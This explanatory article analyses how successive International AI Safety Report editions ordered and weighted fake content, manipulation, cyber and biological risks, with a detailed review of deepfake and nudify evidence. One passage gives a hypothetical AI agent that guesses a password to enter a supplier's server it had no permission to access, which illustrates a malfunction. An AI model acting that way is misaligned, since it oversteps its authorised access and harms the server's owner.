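# How the International AI Safety Report has ranked cyber, biological, chemical and manipulation risks, 2024 to 2026

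## What the report is and how it assesses risks

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how people can limit it. More than 30 countries and international organisations back it, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The series produced five publications between May 2024 and February 2026. The three long ones each contain a chapter on risks that opens with harm people cause on purpose. That part covers four domains: fake content that hurts individuals, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological weapons, a domain that has also included chemical weapons since 2025. No edition ranks the four, so readers have to infer which the experts took most seriously and whether that changed. They can easily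 get this wrong without some knowledge of who writes the report and what its terms mean.

### Mandate and authorship

In November 2023, the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The countries present, together with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a shared scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version, followed six months later. Each edition has been timed for a later summit, the interim one for Seoul, the 2025 edition for Paris and the 2026 edition for India. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

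Independent researchers, most of them from universities and non-profit institutes, write the report and have full discretion over its content. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. The expert totals on the opening pages (75 in 2024, 96 in 2025 and more than 100 in 2026) include advisers and government nominees as well as writers. The 2026 writing team had just over 30 members.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each country nominates an expert, as do the EU, the UN and, since the 2025 edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the interim edition, the panel helped shape the scope and then commented on a full draft. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe its role as "technical feedback only", and the writers adopt the comments they find appropriate. So a government's nominee can object to an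 assessment but cannot block it. In 2024, panel members who still disagreed at the end could put their views on record. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that nothing they did could help. The United States had a panel member from its Commerce Department for the first two editions, but the 2026 edition does not list it among the countries.

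Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft later reviewed drafts of the 2025 and 2026 editions, and OpenAI joined them for 2026.

The International AI Safety Report has never recommended policies. It describes evidence and leaves governments to decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves. It contains no ranked list of threats, and one reason may be that such a list would come close to advice about which to tackle first.

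### Five publications and their cut-off dates

The series began as a yearly report, which soon proved too slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) introduced shorter "Key Updates" in *International AI Safety Report*, explaining that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. The team's article in Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These models were a novelty with unclear implications in January 2025, but millions of people were using them daily by October.

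Two Key Updates followed the 2025 edition. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates the first to 15 October in *First key update* (2025), and AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the second to 25 November. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks, including biological and cyber risks. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covered how researchers, companies and governments manage risk, so it bears on the ranking only indirectly.

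| Publication | Month | Purpose | Evidence runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition | May 2024 | First review, for the Seoul summit | May 2024 at the latest |
| 2025 edition | January 2025 | First full report, for the Paris summit | 5 December 2024 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and their implications for risk | 15 October 2025 at the latest |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Risk management and technical safeguards | 25 November 2025 at the latest |
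| 2026 edition | February 2026 | Second full report, for the India summit | Before December 2025 |

For the interim edition and the two Key Updates, the last column gives the publication date as an outer limit.

These dates matter because an assessment can be out of date by the time it is published. Writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results showing that its o3 model beat every earlier model on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, pointing out that advances of this kind had previously produced new evidence of cyber and biological risks and asking readers to treat the risk assessments as older than the systems then appearing. The same caution applies more strongly to the 2026 edition, which covers nothing that has happened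 in AI during 2026.

### Which AI, and which kinds of harm

All five publications deal with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The term covers both models, which are the trained mathematical core (such as GPT-4), and systems, which are the products built around them (such as the ChatGPT app). AI that can do a variety of tasks within a single science also qualifies, so the biological domain includes specialised tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as well as chatbots. The publications exclude "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. The interim and 2025 editions also left autonomous weapons to other forums.

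The writers sort the risks into three categories. Malicious use is harm that somebody intends. A malfunction is a failure of the system to work as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread adoption of AI across society and the economy, with large-scale job losses as the standard example. (The EU's AI Act gives the term "systemic risk" another meaning, tied to the most capable models.)

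The first two categories differ in whether a person intended the harm, though the technical act may be the same. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to collect last quarter's sales figures. Some of the figures are on a supplier's server that the agent has no permission to enter, so it guesses a password and logs in. This is a malfunction, because nobody asked for a break-in. If a thief tells the same agent to enter the server and copy the customer list, that is malicious use, and it belongs with cyberattacks.

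The cyber domain therefore covers what criminals and states do with AI, while break-ins that AI agents carried out unprompted would appear in another part of the report. Evidence about capabilities is harder to separate this way, because the 2025 edition lists gaining unauthorised access to computer systems among the capabilities that a loss of human control would probably require. A test showing that a model can hack is therefore relevant to both cyber risk and loss of control.

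The categories overlap in other places too. The 2025 edition placed privacy under systemic risks, but its discussion of privacy included malicious actors who use AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people, which is malicious use by the report's own definition. The four domains are therefore the deliberate harms that the report covers under malicious use, and it covers some others elsewhere.

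### Evidence, likelihood and severity

A ranking could order risks by at least three criteria: the strength of the evidence for them, how likely they are, and how much damage they would do. The glossaries define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. That definition doesn't include strength of evidence, which describes how well the probability and severity are known.

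An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking of two risks can depend on the measure used. The first risk is fraud with cloned voices, in which 20,000 people a year lose an average of $5,000 each, or $100 million in total. Police reports and bank records document the cases well. The second is an attack with an AI-designed pathogen that would cost $500 billion. It has never happened, and some specialists put the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year while others say 1 in 100,000. Fraud ranks first on evidence and likelihood, and the pathogen ranks first on severity. Multiplying probability by damage gives the pathogen an expected cost of $500 million a year under the first estimate and $5 million under the second, so whether it ranks above fraud depends on which specialists are right, and there is too little evidence to settle that.

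Most of the language in the editions concerns the first of these measures. In 2024 Bengio described malicious uses as ranging from "relatively well-evidenced ones", such as scams, to others that some experts expected in the coming years. In the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues contrast risks with documented harms and risks that "remain more uncertain but could be severe". Neither description gives a probability. The contributors often disagree about likelihood. According to the 2025 edition, some experts thought dangers such as AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks were decades away, while others expected general-purpose AI to cause societal-scale harm within a few years. The 2026 edition includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, but these are forecasts of AI capabilities.

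A change in wording between editions may therefore reflect new evidence rather than a change in the danger. When a laboratory publishes the results of a new test, the evidence for a risk can become stronger while the danger stays the same. The danger can also grow without any new evidence if attackers improve in secret.

The International AI Safety Report covers risks with weak evidence because of what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if it waits for proof, the harm may occur first. Which risk a reader ranks highest depends largely on how they resolve this dilemma.

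### What the asterisks mark

Some of the evidence has not been peer reviewed. The interim and 2025 editions list criteria for a good source, including that it makes an original contribution, answers likely objections fairly and is open about the limits of its method. Bengio conceded in 2024 that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how convincing a piece of research was.

The reference lists also use an asterisk to mark sources linked to AI companies, though the definition has changed slightly. In 2024 it marked anything an AI company had published, and any preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) with at least half of its authors at such a company. The 2025 note kept that test but specified for-profit companies, relied on the affiliations that authors list, and added a caveat that the marking was not exhaustive. The 2026 note uses the term "industry-affiliated references"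 and drops the restriction to preprints. It also requires more than half of the authors to be at a company, so a preprint split evenly between a company and a university no longer gets an asterisk.

The asterisks don't mark every study with company involvement. Researchers at Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs wrote the AlphaFold 3 paper, published in *Nature*, but it has no asterisk in the interim or 2026 edition. The interim edition's test for authors covered only preprints, but the wording of the 2026 note seems to call for an asterisk. The asterisks also don't show who paid for a study, or whether a company gave outside researchers special access to a model.

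The asterisk on company sources is still worth watching for, because companies can see things that others cannot, such as how models perform in tests before release and what users ask of them. Among the key developments in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers are using AI tools in real cyber operations, citing security analyses by AI companies. They also report that several developers added safeguards against biological misuse after their own tests could not rule out a danger. Both findings bear directly on the ranking. A company might exaggerate such a danger to advertise its model's power, or play it down to avoid regulation, so an asterisk is a reason to look for independent confirmation but doesn't show the direction of any bias.

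### The narrower scope of 2026

The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the writers limited it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They chose this focus because the evidence dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is most limited, and because other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now look at the broader social effects.

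The report dropped its sections on bias, environmental impact, privacy, copyright, the global divide in AI research and the concentration of the market in a few firms. Among systemic risks, it kept the section on the labour market and added one on human autonomy, which covers topics such as over-reliance on AI tools and companion chatbots. A section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, moved from the risk chapter to the risk management chapter.

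All four malicious-use sections stayed. Keeping the one on fake content is a little surprising, because "emerging" is an odd word for scams and sexual deepfakes. The 2025 edition had already called them well established, in the same sentence as biased outputs and privacy violations. The choice makes more sense given the declaration that governments issued after the Bletchley summit, which associated frontier AI with misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and mentioned fairness and privacy among AI's broader effects.

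The cut gave malicious use a larger share of the risk chapter. Excluding the section on open-weight models, the 2025 edition had thirteen risk sections, four of them on malicious use. The 2026 edition has eight, and four are still on malicious use. The share grew because the report dropped other subjects, so it doesn't show that the evidence of misuse had grown.

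## How each edition ordered the domains

All three full editions cover the four domains in the same order. Fake content that harms individuals comes first, followed by manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and finally biological and chemical weapons (only biological ones in 2024). The executive summaries use the same order, and none gives a reason for it. Because no edition prints a ranking, readers have to judge whether the writers' priorities changed by less direct signs, such as the length of each section and which risks appear in the opening highlights, and these signs often conflict.

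### What the section order reflects

The sections on malicious use appear to be ordered by strength of evidence, from the best documented harm to the most speculative. In 2024, Bengio described malicious uses as ranging from "relatively well-evidenced ones", such as scams, to possible future ones, such as the misuse of AI's scientific capabilities. Scams belong to the opening section, on fake content, and the misuse of scientific capabilities is the subject of the closing section, on biology.

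The chapter's part on malfunctions follows a similar pattern. In every edition it starts with ordinary product failures and ends with loss of control, which all three summaries describe as beyond the capabilities of current systems. Systemic risks fit this pattern less well. The 2025 edition covers them in six sections, with the labour market first and privacy fifth. Yet its key findings list privacy violations among the established harms, and large-scale labour market impacts among the risks for which evidence was still emerging. So the report had no general rule of putting the best documented risk first.

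The order could also reflect severity, running from smaller harms such as fraud to larger ones such as an engineered epidemic, though manipulation of opinion is hard to place on that scale. In 2024, ranking the domains from strongest to weakest evidence would have produced much the same order as ranking them from least to most severe, so the order alone couldn't show which ranking the report used.

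By 2026 the evidence had changed enough to distinguish between the two explanations. In that edition's introduction, Bengio and colleagues give harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as examples of risks that "now have robust empirical evidence". Their summary describes AI use for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread, while criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using AI in their operations. If the sections still followed the strength of the evidence, cyberattacks should have moved ahead of manipulation, but they stayed in third place. Ordering the sections by rising severity might explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the writers kept a structure readers already knew.

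Having its own section doesn't show that a risk is serious, either. Bengio opened the malicious-use part of the interim edition by warning that some of the risks in it "may currently not be serious risks at all". He included them to give a comprehensive overview, and added that there were other malicious uses that this part didn't discuss.

### Changes in the section titles

The order stayed the same, but by 2026 every title had changed at least once.

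| Position | Interim edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| 2 | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| 3 | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| 4 | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |

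The biggest change was to the title of the biology section. "Dual use" describes knowledge or tools that serve both good and harmful purposes, so the 2024 title covered the misuse of any science and mentioned no weapon, although the section was almost entirely about biology. The 2025 title was more specific, but it covered a wider subject than the 2024 section because the report had added chemical weapons.

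In 2026 "attacks" became "risks" in this title, while "Cyber offence" became "Cyberattacks". The summaries include no reason for either change. The changes may reflect a judgement about the evidence, since attackers were by then using AI in real cyber operations, whereas the case for biological risk still rested mainly on tests of what models could do. Editorial preference would explain both changes equally well.

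The new titles for manipulation broadened the subject. The interim edition defined disinformation as false information that someone creates or spreads in order to mislead. "Manipulation of public opinion" also covers campaigns that use true statements, and the later title, "Influence and manipulation", also covers attempts to manipulate one person instead of the public.

The 2026 title for the fake content domain emphasizes the crime instead of the victim, but it is a loose description because hacking is a crime too. The boundary between fake content and cyber risks was already blurred in 2024. That year's edition covered phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or other sensitive information, in its section on fake content. Its cyber section gave "social engineering", which includes phishing, as an example of an operation that AI could help to automate. A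 rise in AI-written phishing could therefore count as evidence in either domain, which makes it harder to say that one has overtaken the other.

### How much space each domain received

The contents pages give a rough measure of each section's length. In the 2025 edition, the four sections start on pages 62, 67, 72 and 79, and the part on malfunctions starts on page 88, so the sections run about 5, 5, 7 and 9 pages. In the 2026 edition, the four sections start on pages 45, 50, 57 and 64, and the part on malfunctions starts on page 71, so they run about 5, 7, 7 and 7 pages. The total is about 26 pages in both editions. Biological and chemical weapons took up 9 of those pages in 2025 (35%) and 7 in 2026 (27%).

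The interim edition's sections are too short for this method. They start on pages 41, 42, 44 and 45 and end by page 47, which makes them one or two pages each. Starting pages don't show where on the page a section begins, so each count could be wrong by almost a page in either direction. An error of that size matters little for a nine-page section, but a section counted as one page could fill anywhere from a few lines to nearly two pages.

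The executive summaries are a better basis for comparing all three editions, because each has one entry for each domain. The table gives the word count of each entry, rounded to the nearest five, next to the page counts.

| Domain | Pages, 2025 edition | Pages, 2026 edition | Summary words, interim edition | Summary words, 2025 edition | Summary words, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) | 65 | 70 | 35 |
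| Manipulation | 5 (19%) | 7 (27%) | 55 | 55 | 35 |
| Cyber | 7 (27%) | 7 (27%) | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| Biological and chemical | 9 (35%) | 7 (27%) | 95 | 110 | 65 |
| Total | 26 | 26 | 290 | 305 | 185 |

Biology has the longest entry in every summary, with about a third of the words. That share hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although biology's share of the pages fell by eight percentage points.

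Neither measure is a good guide to how worried the writers were. In 2024 the biology entry was the longest because it took several sentences to explain why there was no strong evidence of a risk. A domain that is easy to describe needs less space, even if it does more harm. Scams need little explanation, for example, but readers have to know something about how people make biological weapons before they can understand the evidence on AI assistance.

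Page counts can be misleading, as the rest of the 2025 edition shows. Its longest risk section was on the environment, at 11 pages, compared with 10 on loss of control and 9 on biological and chemical attacks. The writers dropped the environment section from the 2026 edition when they narrowed the scope.

Page limits may have mattered too. The risk chapter shrank from 96 pages in 2025 to 52 in 2026, and its eight remaining sections each run five to eight pages. Three malicious-use sections are exactly seven pages long, which suggests a shared limit more than three separate judgements about importance. Manipulation gained two pages and biology lost two, possibly only because the sections were made more even in length.

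### Which domains reached the headlines

Each publication opens with a foreword and a page or two of highlights, key findings or key developments. Many readers stop there, so the choice of risks for these pages probably matters more than the section order. The table lists the kinds of misuse in the most prominent of these passages, in order of appearance.

| Publication | Passage | Misuse mentioned, in order |
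|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Highlights | Scams and fake media, hacking, biological attacks |
| 2025 edition, January 2025 | Key findings | Scams, sexual imagery made without consent, child sexual abuse material, hacking, biological attacks |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Foreword | Biological risks, cyber security |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Highlights | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge |
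| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Introduction | Biological risks, cyber offence |
| 2026 edition, February 2026 | Key developments | Biological weapons, cyberattacks |

The editions listed hacking before biological attacks until January 2025, and they have listed biology before cyber since October 2025. This is the clearest change of order in the series. However, the January 2025 order may be left over from the previous May, because the phrase "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" appears in both the interim highlights and the 2025 key findings, in lists of possible future risks that are otherwise identical. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the interim and 2025 editions, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl have been the lead writers since the October update, so the new order could reflect their habits as well as new evidence.

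Biology had gained prominence before it was listed first. In the January 2025 key findings, the *International AI Safety Report* reported new evidence for both hacking and biological attacks. The only practical consequence it mentioned was for biology, where one major AI company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". In the same edition's executive summary, the paragraph on changes in malicious use since the interim edition covers cyber first and biology second, and leaves out fake content and manipulation.

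The 2026 edition lists seven key developments, with biology fourth and cyber fifth. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the order. Strength of evidence is an unlikely reason, because only the cyber entry describes real attacks. The potential number of deaths would be a better reason to put biology ahead of cyber. The order is different in the introduction, which illustrates the dangers of AI first with malware and then with the possibility that systems which summarise scientific literature might help someone plan an attack. The press release of 3 February, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), opens by referring to "emerging risks" without naming a domain.

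The absence of fake content from the 2026 key developments is more striking than the order of biology and cyber. Fake content was prominent in the first two sets of highlights and is the best documented of the four risks. According to its heading, the 2026 list covers notable developments since the previous edition, so a harm that was already common in January 2025 and remained common a year later might not qualify.

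None of the passages in the table mentions manipulation of opinion by name. The closest is the 2024 reference to "fake media", which could cover political deepfakes as well as fraud. Every full edition has a section on manipulation, and the 2026 edition gives it as many pages as cyberattacks, but someone who read only the highlights would hardly know it was one of the four domains.

### What the Key Updates selected

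The two Key Updates cover only selected topics, so neither has a complete set of domains to compare. Bengio published updates partly because of the pace of change and partly to give decision-makers current information before the comprehensive report came out. In a statement in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, he called the October update "a bridge" to that report, which was due before the India summit.

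For *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues chose risk areas where they judged that "substantial new evidence" justified a revised assessment. Its sections cover, in order, biological risk, cyber offence and defence, AI companions, the labour market, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. Only the first two fall under malicious use.

The biology and cyber sections are almost equal in length, at between 350 and 400 words each, roughly three times as long as the section on companions. The biology section covers help with laboratory work, protein design, and the automation of research, including "cloud laboratories" that run experiments for remote customers. It then covers doubts about whether laboratory tests reflect the difficulties of building a weapon. The cyber section starts with a British government forecast for 2027, then covers AI's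 ability to find and repair software flaws, its use by criminals and states, and the unsettled question of whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The surrounding text gives more prominence to biology, however. A paragraph before the individual sections describes the extra safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added because of what their models might know about weapons. The biology section also has a chart of the growing number of AI tools for biology, while the cyber section has no chart. The highlights mention biology, as part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge, but not cyber. The cyber evidence included real criminal use, so it was strong enough to mention there.

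The October update has no sections on fake content or manipulation. Under the stated rule, this means the writers saw too little new evidence to revise the January assessment, not that they thought the risks were small. The rule explains the omission of fake content well, since the 2025 edition had already described it as an established harm. It explains the omission of manipulation less well, because the update's introduction, by Bengio and colleagues, mentions laboratory studies in which AI systems were getting better at influencing people's beliefs and decisions. That sounds like new evidence. Perhaps the writers didn't consider it substantial enough, or perhaps they had to keep the update short.

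In AAP's press release, Bengio explained that the November update focused on risk management because people who follow the risks also need "clear pathways" for dealing with them. Biological risk still has a special role in that update. In the introduction to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that risk management had "taken on new significance". Their leading example is that the same three companies had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models might help someone create biological weapons.

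The October update said that OpenAI was concerned about biological weapons and Anthropic about all four CBRN fields, while Google DeepMind had treated its model's CBRN knowledge as an early warning sign. The November update described all three cases as biological. In the 2026 edition, the key developments mention only biological weapons, but the executive summary uses the same safeguards as evidence for biological and chemical weapons together. Biology may therefore be prominent in the headlines partly because the findings were shortened.

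The November update uses other domains as illustrations. To show that safety can conflict with usefulness, it gives the example of strong coding skills, which are valuable to ordinary customers but also useful for cyberattacks. The discussion of open-weight models mentions fake content because people have modified freely available image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. The highlights return to fake content and describe new tools for marking and tracing AI-generated content.

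No further Key Update seems to have come out since the 2026 edition. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted two when it revised its pages on the series on 1 June 2026. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cited the February edition, with an access date of 21 October.

In the meantime, Bengio helped produce another assessment as co-chair, with the journalist Maria Ressa, of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas in the panel's preliminary report of 1 July, with no separate area for malicious use. Security shares an area with "systems and environmental implications", and the next area covers information, human rights and democracy. The UN report belongs to a separate series with a wider scope, so it doesn't update the order of the four domains.

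## Fake content, fraud and sexual abuse material: first in every edition

The sections on fake content cover text, images, audio and video that criminals and abusers use against particular people. Typical examples are cloned voices used to ask relatives for money and sexual images of people who never posed for them. Nobody seriously disputes that these harms occur, since a single court case or news story is enough to document one. Their frequency is unknown because many cases go unreported. Many victims of sexual deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) are too embarrassed to come forward, and institutions are reluctant to disclose that fraudsters have fooled them.

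### How the evidence wording changed

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) called such content "a relatively well-documented class" of malicious use, but the section offered little documentation. Its only statistic was a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" on a sample of email accounts between January and February 2023, which the report linked to the spread of ChatGPT. A rise over two months in one sample could have many causes, and the report marks the source with an asterisk as company-linked work. The corresponding section of the 2025 edition omits the figure.

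The *International AI Safety Report* is more guarded in that section, describing anecdotal reports of harm as common but finding that "reliable statistics on the frequency and impact" are lacking. This fits poorly with the key findings of the same edition, which list scams and sexual deepfakes among the established harms. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues resolved the tension by distinguishing the occurrence of these harms, which they call "well-documented", from the systematic data on their prevalence and severity, which they call "limited".

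Confidence that the harm exists has grown, but knowledge of its scale has hardly improved. The 2026 introduction's claim of "robust empirical evidence" makes sense only for the harm's existence, because most of the section's evidence comes from incident databases. The OECD's database shows a marked rise since 2021 in monthly reports involving AI-generated content, but reports can also rise because journalists take more interest in the subject.

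### What the surveys measured

The main new evidence in the 2025 edition was a British survey in which 43% of people aged 16 and over, and 50% of children aged 8 to 15, said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months. A comic video of a celebrity counts as much as an attempted fraud, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. They also leave out the most convincing deepfakes, which people don't recognise as fake. The *International AI Safety Report* gives no sample size for the survey. Its summary of the section mentions evidence of "a significant increase" in deepfakes online, but the section cites only this survey, with no earlier figure for comparison.

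For *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 British adults online in May and June 2024 about the kinds of deepfakes they had seen. The sample was designed to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About half had seen deepfakes of entertainers, 18.8% had seen sexual deepfakes made without consent, and 9% had seen fakes that imitated someone they knew for a scam.

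The survey also checked respondents' memory by including invented items in a list of political deepfakes. On average, 9.1% said they remembered the real ones and 3.5% said they remembered the invented ones. If people were as likely to falsely remember a real deepfake as an invented one, more than a third of the apparent recall of real ones was false. The researchers ran no such check for sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, so the error in those figures is unknown.

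The 2026 edition cites this survey when it states, incorrectly, that 15% of British adults have seen deepfake pornography. The 15% is the average for three kinds of harmful deepfake, and the figure for pornography alone is the 18.8% given above. The edition also marks the survey with an asterisk, although all its authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute or the University of Oxford.

The 2026 edition's best figure on how many people have been the subject of a deepfake comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024), a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of the respondents, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

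An older survey produced a much higher figure. According to Sippy and colleagues, Flynn and colleagues questioned 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in 2019, and 14.1% reported abuse involving deepfakes or digitally altered images. That figure includes cases where images were edited without AI and people who had only received threats. Men reported being victims more often than women overall, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence that sexual deepfakes mostly depict women. Neither survey could count people who don't know that fake images of them exist.

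### Sexual deepfakes and "nudify" services

The best-known statistic on the subject, and one of the oldest, comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), in which Ajder and colleagues at the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos they counted online were pornographic. All the content on the five most popular sites for deepfake pornography targeted women. Bengio and colleagues still gave the 96% figure in the present tense in 2026, but it describes a period when making a deepfake took considerable skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nude images on the forum 4chan, notes that face-swapping programs dominated then and that newer image generators have since greatly expanded the practice.

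Sippy and colleagues quote an industry estimate of 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, up 550% since 2019, which implies about 14,700 in 2019. The pornographic share could have risen or fallen since then, because cheap tools have made both sexual images and harmless entertainment easier to produce. The 96% figure also excludes still images, which many of the newer services sell.

Those services include "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The 2026 edition states that the vast majority of them explicitly target women. It cites *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024), in which Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 websites that sell the service. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, they report that 19 of the 20 focused explicitly on undressing women or on the nude female form. The sample is small, but the result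 is so lopsided that a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse it. The result describes how the sites present themselves, not how many people use them or how many victims there are.

The same article shows how far the price barrier has fallen. Makers of custom deepfake videos on a now defunct forum charged an average of $87.50, while the nudify sites charged an average of $0.64. Part of the gap exists because the videos were made to order and the sites are automated, but 64 cents is too little to deter most people.

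Newer research has added evidence about supply. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-enabled sexual content on Fiverr, a mainstream website for hiring freelancers. Of these, 82.8% offered features that make deepfakes possible, and about three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. These figures are strong evidence that the market is growing, but they are a poor guide to the number of victims. More than half of the sellers aimed their services at OnlyFans, where many performers sell images of themselves, so some customers may have been commissioning pictures of their own bodies.

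Evidence on motives is clearer. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, analysed requests for deepfakes and the discussions around them. It found that control and power were more fundamental motives than sexual gratification, and that users often posted the images publicly to humiliate the person shown. A victim may therefore be harmed just as much even if every viewer knows the picture is fake.

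### Child sexual abuse material

The evidence of harm here is strong, but the numbers are especially poor. Both full editions cite the 2023 discovery of hundreds of child sexual abuse images in an open dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Both also describe pupils using nudify apps on their classmates, mostly girls. The 2026 edition relies on a study of 17 American educators for the views of schools. The *International AI Safety Report* also cites a British survey of adults who had recently seen sexual deepfakes, in which 17% thought that some showed minors, though they were guessing at ages.

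The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* added that modified open-weight image models have become the most common means of producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It cites two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a study of deepfake generators. The finding does not include a total number of images.

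The problem is so hard to stop partly because people can download some image generators. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can refuse requests and ban users, but once people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful material, but the update reports that others have undone this with fewer than 100 training examples. Removing such material before training seems to work better. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering out sexual content as an emerging way to make it harder to create intimate images without consent, though it can't help with models already in circulation.

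### Fraud, extortion and the new title

The 2026 edition gave the section a broader title, "AI-generated content and criminal activity", but added almost no new crimes. The 2025 section already covered fraud, identity theft, blackmail, sabotage of reputations and bullying, and the short 2024 section mentioned the first three. The main change to the list in 2026 was to rename "sabotage" as "defamation", with the same description. The new edition also says deepfakes could make evidence in court less reliable, but that is a consequence of fake content, not a new offence.

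The evidence on fraud consists largely of individual cases. Executives have transferred millions to impostors, and ordinary people have sent smaller sums after hearing a voice they mistook for a relative's. Extortionists create compromising images and threaten to release them unless the victim hands over money, secrets or real nude pictures. These cases don't show how much AI has increased criminals' takings, because many of the frauds would have happened anyway with a forged email or a human impersonator.

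Industry counts don't reliably measure how much deepfakes have increased. Sippy and colleagues cite a report by the identity-checking company Sumsub that detected deepfakes rose tenfold between 2022 and 2023. A company detects more fakes if it checks more customers or improves its software, so the true rise could be much smaller. It could also be larger if the best fakes go undetected.

The evidence that fakes can fool people had improved by 2026. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. These results make telephone fraud more plausible as a large-scale threat. But they don't measure how often criminals attempt it or how many people pay, and the listeners weren't deciding whether to send money.

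### Watermarks as a countermeasure

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that software can identify the content as AI-made. It may be a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels, a pattern in a recording's sound waves, or a statistical preference for certain words in text. Other methods attach a cryptographic signature, which can also prove that a photograph came from a camera.

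The assessment of watermarks barely changed between editions. The January 2025 edition described them as helpful but removable by moderately skilled people. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes progress, including a method for images that survives compression and some editing, but it also cites studies in which fairly simple processing removed or forged the signals. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often avoid adding a watermark at all. A study cited in the 2026 edition found that tools for detecting fakes without watermarks performed about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the usual test sets.

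Even a perfect watermark would address only some of these harms. It could help a bank reject a cloned voice, because that fraud works only if someone believes the voice is real. It would do little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her, and child sexual abuse material is harmful whether or not viewers know how it was made. Both full editions acknowledge this limit.

### Why better evidence brought no more space

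The 2026 edition gave the domain no larger share of its pages and left it out of the key developments. One explanation is that the harm was familiar and, for each victim, less severe than a mass-casualty attack. It also fits poorly with the edition's focus on emerging risks, since much of the worst abuse relies on freely available image models that need not be new. Governments would also have learned little from more pages of cases.

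The other reading is that the report undervalues harm to individuals. Sexual deepfakes mainly harm women and girls, and the victims are scattered and often stay silent, so the statistics are poor. A report that gives prominence to new evidence will tend to pass over such a problem. The number of victims may still be large. If the 2.2% from the ten-country survey held in a country with 50 million adults, 1.1 million of them would be victims.

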